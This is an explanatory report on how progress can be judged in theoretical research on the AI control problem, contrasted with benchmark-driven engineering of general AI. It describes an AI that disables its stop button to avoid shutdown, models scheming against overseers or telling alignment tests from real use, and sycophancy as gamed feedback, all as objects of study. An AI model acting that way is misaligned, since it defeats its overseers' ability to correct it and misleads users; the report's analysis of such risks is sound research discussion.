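# What counts as progress in theoretical research on the AI control problem, compared with engineering work on general AI

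## What is the AI control problem, and who works on it in what way?

The AI control problem is how to ensure that an artificial intelligence more capable than its makers does what they intend. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the best-known statement of the problem in *Superintelligence* (2014), and much later research builds on or disputes it. General AI (AGI) is AI able to do most intellectual work that people can do. Engineers who build it can judge their progress by whether a new system does more than the old one. Researchers who approach the control problem through argument and mathematics have no such test, and they disagree about what could take its place.

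Bostrom's *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017) defines the control problem as "how to design AI systems such that they do what their designers intend". It distinguishes this from the political problem of getting the people who command such systems to use them for the common good. Solving the control problem would make the political problem worse if it gave a dictator a perfectly obedient machine.

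Economists call this kind of difficulty a principal-agent problem. One party, the principal, hires another, the agent, whose interests differ and who knows things the principal does not. In a commentary on Bostrom's book for the IEET (Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies), John Danaher gives the example of a buyer who hires someone to view houses. The buyer cannot tell how many houses the agent visited, and the agent will not have to live in the one the buyer gets. Bostrom identifies two such problems in developing advanced AI. A project's sponsors must get the engineers to serve the sponsors' interests, which is a familiar difficulty. The engineers must then get the machine to serve the engineers' interests, but the usual remedies, such as auditing managers or paying them in company shares, may stop working once the machine outperforms everyone who might check on it.

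Bostrom divides possible solutions to the control problem into limiting what the machine can do and giving it suitable aims. He argues that whichever is used must be in place before the machine becomes superintelligent (far more capable than people), because afterwards nobody may be able to constrain it. This explains much of the interest in theory. If engineers get only one attempt at building a superintelligent machine, they cannot rely on watching it fail and repairing it, so some of the assurance that it is safe has to come from reasoning done beforehand.

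*What happens when our computers get smarter than we are?*, a TED talk by Bostrom (2015), describes an AI given the goal of making people smile. While the system is weak, it might tell jokes. A far stronger system could take over the nerve signals that produce a smile and keep everyone grinning. It would then be meeting its stated goal more fully than it did with jokes, without any malfunction, but defeating the purpose for which people set that goal. People could not have predicted this from the jokes, because the weak system had the same goal and lacked only the means.

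Some scholars consider the problem less difficult. The computer scientist Ernest Davis, in his *Review of SuperIntelligence* (2014), denied that ethical behaviour is especially difficult to implement in a machine. The philosopher Nicholas Agar, in *Don't Worry about Superintelligence* (2016), granted that nobody can solve the problem at present, but argued that people may reasonably expect to solve it and that AI research can go ahead on that assumption. Even if Agar is right, somebody still has to solve the problem and be able to recognise a solution.

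### The names of the problem

Most researchers now say "alignment" where Bostrom said "control". In *Position*, a paper for the International Conference on Machine Learning, Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026) trace the phrase "AI alignment" to around 2016 and to people concerned about the risks of highly advanced AI. Academics and companies then adopted it for their own aims. Jha and colleagues argue that the phrase now covers at least three ideals, which differ in what people want to align and in the standard they hold it to.

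A system is aligned under the ideal of task reliability if it does what its developers want on a given task, so a language model that invents facts is to that extent misaligned. Social judiciousness concerns a system's effects on the society that uses it. A system is misaligned under the ideal of takeover avoidance if it steers the world towards outcomes that people do not want, and the worry is about a future system that does so very skilfully while hiding its aim. A recommender system, which picks the next video or article for a user, can meet one ideal and fail another. If its developers ask for clicks and it maximises clicks, it is reliable, but it is not judicious if its users end up addicted or polarised.

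The ideals can also conflict. A project that stops models from inventing facts makes them more reliable and reduces misinformation in society. Someone who fears a takeover may still object unless the project includes specific safeguards, since a more competent and better informed model may also be better at scheming against its overseers. Jha and colleagues grant that some work serves more than one ideal. Filtering training data, for instance, may help both with avoiding a takeover and with social effects, while barely reducing the abilities needed for task reliability. They leave measuring the size of the conflicts to later experiments. Their examples show that the word has no single meaning, but not how much of the field's work the conflict affects.

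The control problem belongs with takeover avoidance because it concerns a machine that its makers could no longer correct if they had got something wrong, though Bostrom's one-line definition, taken alone, sounds like task reliability. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith restates the goal in the newer vocabulary as building superintelligent agents and safely getting their main benefits without losing control of them. The benefits are an important part of this goal because leaving a machine switched off would be safe but would not achieve it.

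Some philosophers still use the older term "control problem". *Don't talk about the AGI control problem*, a post about an article in the journal *Philosophical Studies*, presents the argument that researchers should keep their work on control methods secret, because published work could help a superintelligence resist those methods. If researchers did this, outsiders could not judge their results.

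"AI control" now also refers to a newer and much narrower practice. Its practitioners assume that a model may be working against them, and they use monitoring, restricted permissions and human checks so that it can do little harm even if it is. From here on, this report discusses the control problem in Bostrom's broader sense.

### What each kind of work produces

Engineering on general AI produces the working systems that give rise to the control problem, while experiments on existing models produce measurements. Theoretical work includes both mathematics, which produces theorems, and conceptual research, which uses argument to develop better questions and definitions where neither experiment nor proof can settle the matter yet. AI companies do most of the engineering at the frontier and many of the experiments, alongside universities, government institutes and independent evaluators. Theoretical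 work has come mostly from smaller groups, including the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, California, and from individual academics and independent researchers.

One question is whether an AI will accept correction, a property researchers call corrigibility. A corrigible AI lets its operators switch it off or change its goals, even when that interferes with what it is doing.

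An engineering team would deliver an assistant with a stop button and the software that halts its running jobs when someone presses the button. The team can show that the button works by pressing it, and can show the rest of its progress by what the assistant can do.

Experimenters would put the model through perhaps a thousand simulated jobs, order it to stop halfway through each, and count the runs in which it carried on or disabled the button. The count would apply to jobs like the simulated ones, and may mislead even there if the model can tell a simulation from real work. Still, other researchers can repeat the test and argue about a specific number. Carlsmith (2025), in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, thinks a lot of this empirical work looks like normal science, but suspects that some other forms of alignment research are especially hard to evaluate.

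A mathematician would start from a description simple enough to reason about. Let a machine value finishing its task at *a* and being stopped at *b*. The operators will press the button with probability *p*, and disabling the button costs the machine *c*, which is more than zero. If the machine leaves the button alone, the value it can expect is (1 − *p*)*a* + *pb*. If it disables the button, it gets *a* − *c*. Subtract one from the other, and disabling comes out ahead exactly when

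*p*(*a* − *b*) > *c*.

So a machine that values finishing much more than being stopped has reason to disable the button, even without ill will. A designer who could set *b* equal to *a* would remove that reason, however likely the operators were to press the button. This is a small theorem that holds for every machine that fits the description, but it doesn't show whether any real machine does.

A conceptual researcher would ask whether the theorem captures what people meant by accepting correction. When *b* equals *a*, the machine will use no resources to disable the button, but it also won't use any to repair a loose button or warn the operators that the wire has snapped. The researcher would ask whether a corrigible machine should do those things, and whether any machine it builds must accept correction too. Such work produces a sharper definition, for instance one that separates not resisting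 correction from helping it along. Mathematicians can then try to find out whether any machine could satisfy it.

Researchers cannot tell whether the new definition is better than the old one by pressing a button or counting runs. A theorem is easier to judge because a reader can check that it is true, but a true theorem may still be irrelevant. This difficulty affects theoretical work on control but mostly not engineering, and it is greater in a field without what the historian Thomas Kuhn called a paradigm, a shared stock of problems and methods.

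### Proof, specification and model of the world

People who hope for a mathematical solution use some terms that also have looser everyday meanings. A proof is a series of steps, each following by fixed rules from stated assumptions or earlier steps, so that a person or a program can check it without trusting its author. A specification states precisely what a system must or must not do, for example that the machine sends no further commands to its motors after an operator presses a stop button. A world model describes the system's surroundings in a way that lets one work out what would follow from each action. For the stop button, it would cover how the signal travels and what the motors do when commands cease.

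A proof of safety shows that the system meets its specification if its surroundings behave as the model describes. The machine can still do harm even if the proof is correct. The model may be wrong because the motors behave differently in the cold, or the machine may have started a second machine before anyone pressed the button, when the specification covered only the first.

A passage in Bostrom's 2014 book shows how much a specification would have to contain. Bostrom imagines a programmer who wants a machine to promote happiness. No programming language has "happiness" among its basic terms, so the programmer must define it. Defining it in other human terms, such as the enjoyment of what human nature makes possible, only postpones the work, because those terms need definitions too. The definition must eventually be written in terms of mathematical operations and the contents of memory.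 Developers of today's language models skip this definition and train the model on text and on people's ratings of its answers. The trained model uses the word "happiness" quite well. But it may not pursue happiness, and a developer who wants a proof about the machine's aims still has to write down what the proof should establish.

### Safety work and capability work

People disagree about how to separate research that makes AI safer from research that makes it more capable. They have tried to do so by the effects of the research, the intentions behind it and the methods it uses.

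In *Defining alignment research*, the AI researcher Richard Ngo (2024) raised several objections to classifying research by its effects. Great research tends to have effects in many areas, and these often become apparent only as the work proceeds. Physicists who studied the motions of the stars, for example, ended up with laws that apply to every object on earth. Safety research has also often advanced capabilities. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains models on people's ratings, made language models both more obedient and better at completing tasks. Techniques that help people catch a model's errors will probably also help produce training data for stronger models. The same problem applies even to very abstract research. MIRI kept its work on agent foundations (the mathematical and conceptual study of reasoning, deciding and pursuing goals) secret because it thought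 the results might advance capabilities.

Safety researchers also disagree about which effects are good. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, regards most existing research as useless or harmful, while Paul Christiano has defended the research that developed RLHF. Ngo points out that most work in machine learning improves performance in some narrow area and has hardly any bearing on general AI, so it belongs on neither side.

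One commenter on the post preferred to define alignment research by intention, as research whose goals are primarily about making AI aligned. Ngo answered with the example of Chris Olah, a pioneer of interpretability, the study of what goes on inside neural networks. Under the commenter's definition, someone could read all of Olah's interpretability work and still not know whether it was alignment research, because nobody can say how much of it was motivated by concern about safety and how much by curiosity. Funders who applied the definition would reward people for professing the right concern. The commenter replied that the definition was for advising researchers on what to work on, and that people can judge their own motives more easily than the distant effects of their work. This is reasonable as advice, but the definition is no use for measuring progress, since a researcher can have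 the best of motives and get nowhere for years.

Ngo's own proposal goes by method. One question is whether researchers study a system's usual performance or its worst possible behaviour, which may be very rare. Another is whether they try to make the system work, to describe its behaviour, or to understand the processes inside it. For the difference between describing behaviour and understanding what lies behind it he borrows the words "behaviourist" and "cognitivist" from the history of psychology. The result is a grid, here with a short explanation of each entry:

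| | Average case | Pessimistic case | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering | Scaling (larger models, more data) | RLHF | Adversarial robustness (resistance to inputs designed to cause failure) |
| Behaviourist science | Optimisation science (how training methods behave) | Scalable oversight (supervising work too hard for people to check unaided) | AI control, in the narrow sense |
| Cognitivist science | Concept-based interpretability (finding human concepts inside a model) | Mechanistic interpretability (working out a model's inner mechanisms) | Agent foundations |

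Ngo defines capability research as work near the top left corner of his table and alignment research as work near the bottom right, with a spectrum in between. He admits that where he places each field is subjective. He puts adversarial robustness in the engineering row because the fixes that work best are improvised, although scientists have studied the failures rigorously.

A later reviewer of the post agreed with the direction of the proposal but suggested separating robust methods from fragile ones, instead of worst cases from average cases. Fragile methods are good enough when people can tolerate failures and fix the system after each one, but people need robust methods when even one failure is unacceptable. The reviewer also asked for precision and for attention to the human side, since people are themselves confused about what they prefer. Precision alone is not enough, since scaling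 laws, the formulas that relate a model's performance to its size and training data, are precise but don't explain the underlying mechanism.

On either version, theoretical work on the control problem counts as the purest form of alignment research. The commenter who wanted to classify research by intention saw no particular reason for more people to do this work, and thought a move into agent foundations might even do harm. Ngo agreed, and promised a note saying that a field's place on the spectrum should also depend on how feasible its research is. But judging feasibility requires knowing how far the research has progressed, and the grid has no axis for progress.

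## How do engineers know that general AI is advancing, and why do their measures not carry over?

Engineers tell whether general AI is advancing by giving each new system tasks and scoring what it does. They have never needed to agree on what intelligence is. John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence" in a proposal for a 1956 workshop, left intelligence undefined. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (Nguyen, 2026) recounts how researchers went on to study particular abilities, such as solving problems and using language. Their idea of intelligence shifted as machines mastered things that had seemed hard. The engineering could go ahead because they could score each ability.

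### The feedback loop

An engineer chooses a task, such as fixing software bugs, and builds a benchmark, which is a collection of a few hundred examples with a rule for telling good fixes from bad ones. The engineer then changes something about the system, perhaps its training data or how training rewards it, and compares the new version's score on the benchmark with the old version's. If the score went up, the engineer keeps the change, without needing to know why it helped, and starts the next round from the new version.

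AI engineers use the same scores to judge their systems and to improve them. Nguyen, who works at Google DeepMind, finds no clear counterpart to this loop in many other fields. Doctors cannot test treatments on patients this way, for practical and ethical reasons. Engineers in older fields rely on theory to guide their designs, whereas an AI team can raise a score for years without a theory of the system it is improving.

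### Pretraining loss

The most basic score comes from pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large body of text. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation. Developers take text that they kept out of training and look up the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next. They take the negative natural logarithm of each probability and average the results:

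*L* = −(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ) / *n*.

This average is called the loss, or log-perplexity, and lower is better. A model that gave three successive tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.8 would have a loss of about 0.77. A model that gave every token a probability of 1 would have a loss of zero.

OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's own loss figures in November 2026. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) reports that GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and that a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. The typical probability the models gave the correct token (the geometric mean) therefore rose from 37% to 40% and then to 47%.

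OpenAI scored 13 models on the same sample of its own code. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham analysed the results for METR, which evaluates AI models, in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026). The models' loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast.

The cause of the change of pace is less clear. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), a set of posts on the forum LessWrong, suggests that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and that its researchers' improvements from that period all went into one model around March 2026. Spare computing power then allowed a few larger training runs in quick succession. If that is right, part of the speed comes from a backlog and may not last.

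Loss also leaves out much of what makes a system useful. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) points out that GPT-5.2 barely improved on GPT-4's loss after almost three years. OpenAI's progress in that period came almost entirely from later stages of training and from models that reason before they answer. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success.

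Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, has a similar reservation in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He calls loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but sees drawbacks in basing a limit on it. Pachocki had proposed such a limit, under which companies would commit not to go below a certain loss until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a milestone. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think the proposal would do some good, but that developers could game it. For example, they say it is surely possible to build an extremely capable model that never uses the letter Z. Such a model would presumably look weak when tested on ordinary text.

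Eliezer Yudkowsky remarked of OpenAI's chart that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss. Engineers can often use scaling laws to forecast the next model's loss, but they can't work out from that forecast what the model will be able to do, still less what it will try to do.

### Freelance projects and coding tests

Engineers can also test whether a system can do whole jobs. For *Remote Labor Index* (2025), Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues gave AI agents real paid freelance projects and counted how often the result was at least as good as a human professional's. In October 2025 the best agent met this standard on 2.5% of the projects. By November 2026 the best agent, Claude Fable 5.2, met it on 41.3%, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Two other leading models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, reached about 21%. Even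 if the exact percentages are unreliable, agents now finish many jobs that they could not finish a year earlier.

Other benchmarks no longer measure progress reliably. SWE-bench Verified consists of real faults from public software projects, and a system succeeds if its repair passes the project's automatic tests. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026), OpenAI said in February 2026 that the benchmark had lost its value. Models had seen some of the problems during training, so success might reflect memory more than skill. Many of the tests that OpenAI audited also rejected correct repairs. Because memory raises scores and faulty tests lower them, a small difference between two good models is now weak evidence that one is more skilled.

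A repair that passes the tests may still not be good. METR's *Notes* describe a March 2026 study in which the software's maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the test-passing repairs by recent AI agents.

Nguyen lists other ways a benchmark can mislead. Image classifiers recognise cows much more readily on grass than on a beach, which suggests that they have partly learned to recognise grass. Slightly changing the tasks in a benchmark can also reorder its ranking of methods, so a method can look better only because of which tasks were chosen.

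None of this stopped the systems from improving, as the freelance results show. Engineers can cope with a benchmark that is no longer reliable because they can check it against people's judgment of the work. A maintainer can read the repair and a client can look at the finished project, and if they disagree with the score, somebody can write a better test. Researchers on the control problem can't check their measures this way, because the machine they worry about doesn't exist yet, and once it does, people may be unable to judge its work or correct it.

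### Why reality corrects beliefs but not goals

Yudkowsky argued in 2013 that good goals are harder to verify than good beliefs. The funder Open Philanthropy published a transcript of the conversation, which included the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt and Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic.

Yudkowsky said that an AI with badly mistaken beliefs soon runs into trouble, because "reality bites back". If it believes that things fall upward, its predictions fail, and the parts of the system that still work can detect the error. Experience does not correct goals in this way, because no observation contradicts a goal. If a fault changes a tenth of the machine's utility function, the rule by which it scores outcomes, the other nine tenths cannot detect the change. A machine that maximises paperclips does not learn from experience that it should have maximised something else.

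Amodei suggested that safety and competence might still go together, because a large share of the AIs that would otherwise destroy the world might first make some gross mistake about how the world works and so never become a threat. Yudkowsky accepted that there was a correlation, but said it existed only because an AI has to work in order to be safe, and that an unsafe AI could still work. By a safe AI he meant one that successfully pursues good aims, so a machine that does nothing would not qualify.

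As engineers get better at making systems work, seeing a system work is weaker evidence that it is safe, unless the same improvements also produce more safe designs. Suppose that 20 out of 100 possible designs work, and that the only 2 safe designs are among them. Seeing a design work then raises the chance that it is safe from 2% to 10%. If engineering improves until 80 designs work but still only 2 are safe, seeing one work raises the chance only to 2.5%.

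Amodei and Steinhardt thought there was such a connection, because a badly built goal would often make a system fail visibly. Yudkowsky's example was an AI similar to Bostrom's, which had the goal of making people smile, but Yudkowsky's ends by covering the world in smiley faces. Steinhardt called this AI extraordinarily dysfunctional. He said that the world changes all the time, so a system that depends on surface regularities would break down long before it became superintelligent. Yudkowsky replied that the AI had always understood the difference between happiness and a smiley face, and had achieved its goal both before and after the change. He said its programmers had misunderstood it because, in 10,000 past successes, they could observe its behaviour but not its goal.

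Steinhardt also questioned the line between beliefs and goals. If engineers design a machine to infer what people want, its goals depend on what it has learned, so a fault that damages one should damage the other. Yudkowsky agreed that this design was possible, but said engineers would have to build in the link between learning and goals explicitly.

He also doubted that the machine would learn the right thing. To predict people well, it would need to know what makes them approve, including all the ways of fooling them. An AI that left these out would make worse predictions, so improving its predictions would lead it to a concept that its makers did not intend. Steinhardt thought that it would also learn people's actual desires, as one concept among perhaps a thousand, but accepted that nothing would tie that concept to its actions. Amodei suggested that an AI that dealt with people over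 a long period might need to know the difference between a fulfilled life and an addict's pleasure, but Yudkowsky saw no reason why a paperclip maximiser would.

Some of this has since been tested. Steinhardt predicted that people would look for ways to specify goals other than by hand, because they would want AI to do more complicated things. Yudkowsky expected the work to be neglected even 30 years later. Steinhardt was closer to the truth, since companies now train models on people's ratings and have commercial reasons to do it well. Users also notice many of the resulting models' faults, such as invented facts and ignored instructions, and engineers try to fix them.

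Sycophancy, which Nguyen defines as the tendency of chat models to agree with users at the expense of the truth, is a harder case for Amodei and Steinhardt. Nguyen gives it as an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure becomes less reliable once people make it a target. Sycophancy improves a model's score, and if people prefer answers that agree with them, the feedback loop strengthens it, much as Yudkowsky feared. Researchers discovered it anyway because they could compare the answers with the truth.

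Yudkowsky argues that a machine with the wrong goals has no reason of its own to notice or repair them, and the reply doesn't refute this. Amodei and Steinhardt were relying on the machine's builders to notice, and builders often do notice faults that spoil a product. But builders can fix a fault only if they can recognise a bad result and still change the machine afterwards, and the control problem is about a machine for which they may be unable to do either.

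METR reported in November 2026 that recent models are increasingly able to tell alignment tests from capability tests, so good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence of how they would behave elsewhere. This is less of a problem for capability tests, because although a model may hide an ability, a model that repairs a program has shown that it can.

### Three kinds of rigor

Nguyen distinguishes the two kinds of work by the rigor each demands. Conceptual rigor means using clear terms and stating assumptions explicitly. Epistemic rigor means producing results that others can reproduce, making predictions before the experiment, and explaining why a method works. Operational rigor means building systems that perform reliably in practice, and benchmarks are one of its main tools. In established engineering, reliability usually rests on understanding, but Nguyen argues that in today's AI operational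 rigor substitutes for understanding.

In symbolic AI, an earlier approach based on explicit rules, researchers could trace every step, but the systems performed poorly outside carefully controlled settings. Classical statistical learning, which also preceded deep learning, had theorems about how well a model would do on new data, and theory guided much of its progress. Deep learning gave up much of this traceability and theoretical grounding but achieved far more. A sceptic could use this history to argue against theoretical work on control, since AI advanced fastest once researchers stopped waiting for theory.

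According to Nguyen, engineers pursuing general AI can define it by performance on certain tasks, build benchmarks for those tasks and improve the scores, and they may succeed without any theory of intelligence. Alignment is different because it also concerns what a system must not do. Deciding which behaviour to rule out requires conceptual work, including a choice between moral outlooks. Researchers then have to find out whether the system keeps its intended objectives under conditions unlike those of its training, but nobody has a generally reliable way to tell when an input is too different from the training data for a network to handle. Nguyen adds that as powerful models become cheaper to develop, malicious people can optimise them for harm just as effectively by the same methods.

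This is a good argument that benchmarks are not enough, but it doesn't show that theoretical work will provide what they lack. Nguyen applies the argument mainly to highly capable systems that act on their own, and counts as operational much of the work that makes present models more honest and obedient, such as training on people's ratings. The theorist's problem also keeps changing, because each generation of systems brings new abilities and new ways to fail that existing concepts may not fit. Nguyen expects conceptual rigor to make disagreements more precise without ending them, and that kind of progress is much harder to score than a repaired program.

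## What can progress mean in a field without agreed methods?

Thomas Kuhn gave the best-known account of how scientists work once they agree on their methods. In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), he called this normal science and compared it to solving puzzles. Someone doing a crossword expects it to have a solution and knows roughly how to look for it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Kuhn*, scientists can work this way because they share a paradigm, which in the narrow sense is a piece of research they all accept as a model of good work. Newton's *Principia* was a paradigm for later physicists, who found new puzzles in it, took their methods from it and judged their solutions by how well they resembled Newton's.

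When the paradigm changes, the standards can change too. Many people in the seventeenth century faulted Newton's account of gravity because bodies acted on each other across empty space and he could not say how. Once physicists had accepted the theory, they did not fault Coulomb's law of electric attraction for the same gap, and they counted its resemblance to Newton's law in its favour.

Before a field has a paradigm, rival schools use different procedures and assumptions, and spend much of their energy arguing about fundamentals. Kuhn thought one school could still make progress, and might solve the shared problems so impressively that members of the other schools joined it.

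The philosopher Imre Lakatos judged whole research programmes, meaning sequences of theories built around the same core of ideas. He called a programme progressive if its new theories predicted surprising facts and some of the predictions came true. His example was Edmond Halley, who used Newton's mechanics to correctly predict when a comet would return. In a degenerating programme, people only explain events afterwards. Lakatos accused Marxists of this because their theory had predicted that the first socialist revolution would happen in the most industrialised society, and they had to explain why it happened in Russia.

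Lakatos needed a different test for programmes that do not try to predict anything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* describes how he applied one to the work of Rudolf Carnap, who wanted a logic that would show how far evidence supports a scientific theory. Carnap split this problem into smaller ones, solved some and found that others led to further problems. He ended up writing technical papers about drawing coloured balls from an urn. Lakatos accepted that a programme could change its problem if the new one was more interesting, but thought Carnap was by then mostly solving problems he had created himself.

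Theorists of the control problem run the same risk. A researcher may start with a simple machine and its stop button, then spend years on variants of the button that have less and less to do with any machine people might build. One precaution is to say beforehand what would count as failure, as the Alignment Research Center (ARC) has tried to do for its work.

Larry Laudan developed Kuhn's idea of defining progress in terms of problems. Dellsén's *The Noetic Approach* explains that, on this view, a science progresses when it has fewer unsolved problems or when those that remain matter less. Scientists can do this by solving a problem, or by dropping or downgrading one that perhaps has no solution. Newton solved a problem when he explained falling apples and the moon's orbit by one law. Physicists arguably dropped one when they stopped asking for the mechanism behind gravity. The Stanford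 Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Progress* contrasts this approach with Karl Popper's idea that successive theories may come closer to the truth.

Measuring progress by counting problems suits theoretical work on control, since researchers can do it without a superintelligent machine to observe. But they can't treat a problem as less important just because they can't solve it. The problem of how to stop a machine from disabling its stop button matters just as much if nobody can work it out. Dellsén himself ties progress to understanding, which is closer to what many theorists of control say they want.

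### Can agent foundations have a paradigm?

Theorists of AI control lack the shared standards found in complexity theory, the study of how much time and memory computations need. A complexity theorist can usually place a new paper at once, without looking at who wrote it. The paper may give a faster method for some problem or prove that every method needs at least a certain number of steps, and anyone with basic training in the field can see why the result matters. A reader of a new alignment paper often has to guess from the author's name and a few keywords which school it belongs to and what it is supposed to help with.

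The lack of agreed methods doesn't mean the field should choose a paradigm quickly. Researchers could build one around an idea such as agency and hope that fully understanding it would make the control problem easy. But sciences have often taken decades or centuries to get from their original paradigm to the questions that later seemed fundamental, and powerful AI may arrive sooner than that. Researchers could instead decide now what kind of AI they are talking about and what good behaviour would be, which would give them a well-defined problem but perhaps the wrong one.

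Agent foundations may also be too close to mathematics to have the kind of paradigm physics has. Alex Altair and Elizabeth discussed this in a published dialogue while planning a study of how chaos theory got its paradigm. Elizabeth had been using "paradigm" to mean a single solution to seemingly unrelated problems. Plate tectonics, for example, explained both mountains and the magnetic stripes on the ocean floor, and geologists could use what they knew about one to make predictions about the other.

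Altair, who works on agent foundations, thought a paradigm there would come about differently. Somebody would publish a framework, and everyone who read it would agree it was right. His main example was the "effective method", mathematicians' term for a calculation that a person could carry out by following instructions. In the early twentieth century, they agreed roughly on what the term meant but not on a definition. Alan Turing then described a simple imaginary machine that follows instructions step by step, and his colleagues found the description convincing. Over the next few years, they proved that each rival definition was either equivalent to Turing's or covered only part of it. Turing had predicted no observation, but Altair thought Turing's work helped people build better computers.

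Elizabeth asked whether agent foundations was already reducing anyone's confusion, and Altair said it was not. He also granted that people can feel much less confused while their beliefs still make no sense. His examples are less encouraging than they look because he chose them from among the successes. Other frameworks may have seemed just as convincing to their first readers and produced nothing useful. Engineers also soon had computers and telephone networks on which to test the ideas of Turing and of Claude Shannon, Altair's other example. Nobody can yet test a theory of superintelligent agents on a real one.

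Researchers often call a field without agreed methods pre-paradigmatic, and a critic may object that the label excuses a lack of results. A commenter on the post *Does your paradigm beget new, good, paradigms?* worried that outsiders take the term to mean that people sit around being confused for years. The objection is partly right, because the label is no evidence that results are coming. Kuhn described how some fields matured, but he gave no reason to think that every confused field will.

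The post recounts a conversation with John Wentworth, who studies "natural abstractions", concepts that very different minds might all arrive at. Wentworth did not think his own approach was a good paradigm, but expected it to lead to a better one. When asked how many paradigms away the right one was, he guessed three. The post recommends asking whether a line of research is likely to produce better paradigms, as well as whether it is making progress now, with the caveat that people may not be able to answer accurately.

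Another commenter thought that groups agree much more easily on whether someone has solved a problem than on whether they have the right concepts. Once someone has made a thing work, even people who disliked their ideas have to concede that it works. The commenter granted that a field's shared problem can be confusion itself, as it was for mathematicians in Turing's time, but thought this was uncommon.

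### Signs of progress

Theorists who cannot show a working system need other signs that they are making progress. The table lists seven, with examples from older fields where people could later tell whether the sign was reliable.

| Sign | What would count | Example | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less confusion | People can reason about a subject without contradicting themselves | After Georg Cantor, mathematicians could compare the sizes of infinite sets | People may feel clear about ideas that make no sense |
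| A vague question made formal | A mathematical definition captures what people meant | Shannon defined the amount of information in a message | The definition may leave out what mattered most |
| One problem reduced to another | Anyone who can solve the second problem can also solve the first | Anyone who can square numbers can multiply them, since *xy* = ((*x* + *y*)² − (*x* − *y*)²)/4 | The second problem may be just as hard |
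| An impossibility result | A proof rules out every method of a certain kind | Turing proved that no program can tell, for every program, whether it will ever stop | The cases that matter may not meet the proof's assumptions |
| Survival of attempts at refutation | Able critics look hard for a counterexample and find none | Codebreakers attack a published cipher for years without success | The critics may have lacked time or the right idea |
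| A new prediction | A theory leads people to expect something surprising, and it happens | Astronomers saw starlight bend near the sun, as Einstein had predicted | A theory that fits today's systems may fail for later ones |
| Agreement among independent researchers | People with different starting points reach the same result | Newton and Leibniz both developed the calculus | People who share teachers or funders may share mistakes |

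MIRI made reducing confusion its main aim and called this deconfusion. Nate Soares (2018), one of its researchers, described it as being able to think about a topic "without continuously accidentally spouting nonsense". At ten, Soares wondered how eight plus infinity could still be infinity, and what would happen if he subtracted infinity from both sides. The best mathematicians of 1700 were no less confused about infinity. By twenty, he had learned better concepts from other people's work, without having to be as good a mathematician as Cantor.

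Soares regards this ability to pass ideas on as central. Michael Faraday understood a great deal about electromagnetism by intuition, but could convey it only through hundreds of pages of laboratory notes and diagrams. James Clerk Maxwell read them and expressed the content in three lines of mathematics, which other physicists could build on. This suggests that researchers can roughly test deconfusion by checking whether newcomers who have learned a concept make fewer mistakes, including on questions their teacher never discussed.

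MIRI's own claims are harder to test. Soares recalls that in 1998 even serious people said things about AI that now sound confused, for example that a machine clever enough to kill everyone would also be clever enough to see that it shouldn't. He thinks machine-learning scientists began to take the risk seriously only after the main people warning about it had become less confused. But AI systems had also become far more capable by then, which may explain much of the change. He credits MIRI with early statements of problems such as corrigibility, new theories of rational decision, and logical induction, a method of assigning probabilities to mathematical claims. He admits that people had to judge the progress mostly by abstract argument, with few demonstrations to support it.

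A formal definition gives critics something definite to attack. Lakatos showed how this works with a conjecture about polyhedra, which are solids with flat faces. If *V*, *E* and *F* are the numbers of corners, edges and faces, the conjecture is that

*V* − *E* + *F* = 2.

A cube has 8 corners, 12 edges and 6 faces, and 8 − 12 + 6 = 2, so the formula holds. A square picture frame with bevelled sides has 16 corners, 32 edges and 16 faces, and 16 − 32 + 16 = 0, so the formula fails. A defender can reply that the conjecture was only about "normal" polyhedra, which have no hole through them. But a cube with a square hole through it, which leaves a ring-shaped face at each end, has 16 corners, 24 edges and 10 faces and satisfies the formula, so the new definition excludes too much. If the defender kept adjusting the definition to fit, the conjecture might end up as the claim that the formula holds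 for all polyhedra for which it holds.

Lakatos thought that mathematicians learn from such exchanges because each counterexample can expose an unnoticed assumption. The same exchange can go wrong in work on control. Suppose someone proves that corrigible machines never resist being switched off, and meets every objection by narrowing the meaning of "corrigible". The theorem will survive all attempts to refute it, but eventually "corrigible" will just mean "doesn't resist being switched off", and the theorem will be true by definition.

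Many ideas in the field are still too vague to attack in this way. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) collects some of them in its research agenda. One is a hypothesis about debate, a method in which AI systems argue with each other to help a person judge a question too hard to judge unaided. The hypothesis is that as the debaters have to follow more rules of logical consistency, the room for false arguments shrinks faster than the room for true ones. AISI's *Learning Theory* calls for a formal version of this hypothesis and an experiment to test it.

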